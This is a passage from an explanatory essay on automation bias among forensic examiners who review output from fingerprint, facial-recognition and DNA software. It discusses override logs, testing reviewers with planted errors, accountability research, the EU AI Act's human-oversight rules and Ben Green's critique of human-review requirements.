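The case for giving algorithms more influence comes largely from other fields. Swofford and Champod cite a review of 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business, in which statistical methods were on average about 10% more accurate than human judgement. Practitioners in those fields often resisted the methods anyway. Resistance tends to be strongest among experts whose decisions have serious consequences and whose field has traditionally relied on personal judgement, all of which is true of forensic examiners. Swofford and Champod also cite research in which forensic practitioners who could use an algorithm tended to disregard it in favour of their own opinion.

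Fingerprint examiners' most common objections to reporting probabilities were that defence lawyers would use them to create reasonable doubt and that jurors would not understand them, according to a survey that Swofford and Champod describe in their 2022 article. About a third of those who still reported categorical conclusions seemed open to probabilities but hesitated to adopt them. An examiner who objects to expressing uncertainty in court might still rely heavily on a candidate list.

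Lawyers tend to ask whether the defence can challenge the program. Swofford and Champod summarise a proposal by the legal scholar Imwinkelried for cases where the developer wants to keep the source code secret. The defence would first have to show that the conditions of the case are outside the range covered by the validation studies, or at its edge. The developer could then choose between handing over the code and letting the defence test the program under those conditions. Testing may be more useful for an examiner's report, because it can show how often the program fails on similar samples, while even the developer may not understand the code of a machine-learning system.

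If a judge excludes the algorithm, the examiner's opinion can probably stand without it at Level 2, but at Level 4 the laboratory has no other conclusion to offer. Another legal scholar, Nutter, expects that the US Constitution's right to confront witnesses will require an expert who can answer questions in person. This would be an obstacle to using Level 5 in criminal trials, because nobody from the laboratory would have examined the evidence.

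### What an override record should contain

An override record should let somebody else reconstruct what the examiner thought before and after the software's output appeared. Here is an invented entry from a fingerprint search:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software and settings | Version 4.2, all fingers, limit of 20 candidates |
| First judgement | 10:14, "inconclusive"; two minutiae marked as doubtful |
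| Output shown | 10:31, first place, score of 3,120 |
| Final judgement | 10:33, "identification" |
| Reason for the change | "Looked again at the two doubtful minutiae and now consider them clear" |
| Who resolved the conflict | Nobody; the examiner now agreed with the software |

The final decision agrees with the software's output, so this is not an override, and a log of overrides alone would omit it. But a supervisor looking for automation bias needs to see this case more than most, because the examiner changed two points from doubtful to clear within two minutes of seeing a high score. The change may be right, and since the stated reason refers to specific features, a second examiner who has not seen the score can check whether they are clear.

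A log of overrides would have missed the worst errors in the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, because it would have recorded agreement whenever a participant gave up a correct judgement for the software's wrong one. A useful log therefore records every comparison and marks any change towards or away from the software's answer.

The version and settings matter because an update can change the output. Swofford and Champod recommend checking regularly that software or hardware changes have not affected how the algorithm runs. If a laboratory finds a fault in one version, it can use the log to identify which cases to reopen. The recorded settings also show whether an analyst ran the program several times. This is important for DNA software because changing one threshold can greatly alter the likelihood ratio.

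When the examiner's conclusion still differs from the software's result, the laboratory should record who settled the matter and what that person had seen. A supervisor who has seen the software's score is not an independent judge of a dispute about it. Recording names also lets auditors check whether the higher-ranking person's view prevails, as it seemed to in the field study of firearms casework.

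Swofford and Champod want laboratories to publish their procedures for resolving conflicts between examiner and software, and to audit casework as well as testing examiners. An audit of only the disputed cases will miss any error that the examiner and the software share. Audits should also include a random sample of the cases in which they agreed, with another examiner repeating the comparison blind.

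### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Suppose that two laboratories each make 1,000 comparisons with software that labels every pair "same" or "different". Their examiners override the software equally often:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 985 | 920 |
| Software wrong | 15 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 12 | 12 |
| Right outputs overridden | 8 | 8 |
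| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** |
| Share of software errors caught | 80% | 15% |
| Wrong final decisions | 11 | 76 |

Laboratory A has good software and attentive examiners. Laboratory B has worse software, and its examiners accept most of the software's errors. In casework neither laboratory knows the true answers, so each sees only its own 20 overrides and cannot tell which column describes it.

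Test items with known answers would quickly distinguish the two laboratories. If each laboratory slipped in 40 comparisons on which the software was wrong, A's examiners would catch about 32 and B's about 6. Allowing for chance, these results would suggest a true catch rate between 65% and 90% at A and between 7% and 29% at B. Picking test items at random would be much less efficient, because only about 15 in every 1,000 would contain an error at Laboratory A. Each laboratory should instead choose pairs that its own software gets wrong, such as close non-matches with high scores. It also needs items that the software gets right, to measure how often examiners overturn correct output and to avoid teaching them that the software is usually wrong.

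A high override rate isn't good evidence of careful review either. Ben Green (2022) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. At Laboratory A, a 10% override target would require 100 overrides. The software made only 15 errors, so at least 85 of those overrides would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

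### Having to justify a decision

Examiners might check the software more carefully if they have to answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in 2000 on students using an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, counts the experiment among those in which accountability improved performance, but says there is surprisingly little research on accountability between people and machines.

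The result was weaker among professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable did not significantly affect their performance. However, pilots who said they already felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also reported their results by whether people saw themselves as accountable.

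The researchers looked for the pattern among the pilots only after the experiment, and it does not show that feeling accountable makes people check more carefully. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel responsible and to double-check. Forensic examiners resemble the pilots more than the students, because they already work under professional rules and may have to defend their conclusions in court. An extra form to sign might therefore change little. None of these experiments involved forensic examiners, so a laboratory that introduces such a rule should test whether it works.

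The rule's design could also make examiners more likely to defer to the software. Some agencies that use risk-scoring software require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, a practice that Green says still needs evaluating. Only people who disagree with the software have to do this extra work, so an examiner with a backlog could avoid it by agreeing. If examiners had to write a short reason for every conclusion before seeing the output, agreeing would take as much work as disagreeing.

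### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Its rules on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, cover systems the Act classes as high-risk. The companies that supply these systems, called providers, must enable the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limitations, interpret the output correctly and disregard or override it. Providers must also enable those people "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output.

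Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the rule is hard to enforce and that its focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that ordinary compliance tests do not easily fit such a requirement. A regulator can check that a manual contains a warning, but would need to give reviewers some wrong output to find out whether the warning works.

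Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a security video. Nobody may act on an identification from the system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police face searches, where a mistake can lead to an arrest, may therefore be exempt.

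Even where the rule applies, it does not explicitly require that the second person be unaware of the first person's conclusion. The word "separately" could mean blind verification or just two signatures. In the Robert Williams case, the second examiner approved a colleague's lead in four minutes.

Other duties fall on deployers, the organisations that use the software. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must:

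- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
- document every use of remote biometric identification on recorded material, in the police file where there is one

Police may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of such a search. When they search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must also request authorisation within 48 hours at the latest, from a court or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They do not need authorisation to first identify a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption seems to cover many searches of crime scene video.

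Six months is too short for many criminal cases. Detroit police arrested Williams about ten months after the face search, and the examiner testified about the search nearly four years after running it. But the Act also requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which a police agency could reasonably read as lasting until any prosecution and appeal are over.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agency cannot avoid the high-risk rules by saying that an examiner makes the final decision. The Commission's examples of high-risk software for assessing evidence include programs that look for manipulated images or forged signatures.

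These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone systems, which include biometric systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already in use may have longer. An online guide by SAIG, written before the final amendments, gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for public authorities to make existing high-risk systems comply.

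The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it rewrote a separate duty to train staff, which already applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text, which requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A police force could therefore comply by running a course, even if its detectives did not learn that a candidate is only a lead.

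### Rules in the United States

American rules differ by state and city. A 2020 Washington State law lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". Green found that neither this law nor similar policies elsewhere define "meaningful" precisely. Under these policies, reviewers are generally expected to have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider other information.

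Detroit's 2024 settlement is much more specific. It bars arrests based only on a face search and a line-up. That restriction would have covered the Williams case, but a ban on relying "solely" on software might not have, because the detective also had a witness's identification. The federal judge in the Kentucky case took a similar view of uncorroborated matches. Neither text requires measuring how well reviewers catch errors.

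The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a bill proposed in Congress in 2019, focused on the software. According to Swofford and Champod, it would have banned forensic programs that had not been tested under a federal scheme, and stopped developers from using trade secrets to keep the defence from examining their programs. Such testing would show how often a program is wrong, but a separate test would be needed to show how examiners respond to its wrong answers.

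### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that rules on human review can be harmful as well as ineffective. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms and found that 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

He thinks all three approaches assign people a job they cannot do. A rule against "solely" automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having somebody approve the output. Reviewers who are given discretion often override the wrong cases, because they struggle to tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. In London, police officers judged matches from live facial recognition to be correct three times as often as they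 were. Explaining how an algorithm works may not help, since in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong output more.

The review requirement then makes flawed software look safe enough to use, and shifts the blame to its users when it fails. Green points out that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it. After Williams's arrest, the software companies blamed the people who had used it, and Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to deploy the system. The court papers partly support him, because individual officers did not control the detective's lack of training or the gaps in the examiners' rules.

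Green's claim that people cannot do the job is too broad for forensic comparison. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of his other evidence concerns predictions about what a defendant will do, which a judge cannot check at the time, whereas an examiner can look at the two prints. The untrained volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues rejected most false face matches, and the fingerprint examiners tested by Hicklin and colleagues accepted very few wrong candidates. However, neither group saw the software's scores or labels, so the results show what reviewers can do when the output is hidden.

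Green's objection is stronger for some software outputs than for others. Human review removes many errors from candidate lists, where most entries are wrong, but it can easily add errors to match labels that are nearly always right. The objection is strongest for a calculated likelihood ratio, which an analyst has no simple way to check.

Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, Green would require it to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable, give evidence that the planned human review works, and obtain public approval. If the evidence is lacking, the agency should not use the algorithm for that decision. He calls for a ban on police facial recognition, which would prevent wrongful arrests like Williams's, but police would also lose any leads they could not have found another way.

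A forensic laboratory could meet his demand for evidence without a new law by publishing how many planted software errors its examiners catch and how many correct software answers they overturn. If its results looked like Laboratory B's, the laboratory could no longer present its examiners as a safeguard against the software's mistakes.
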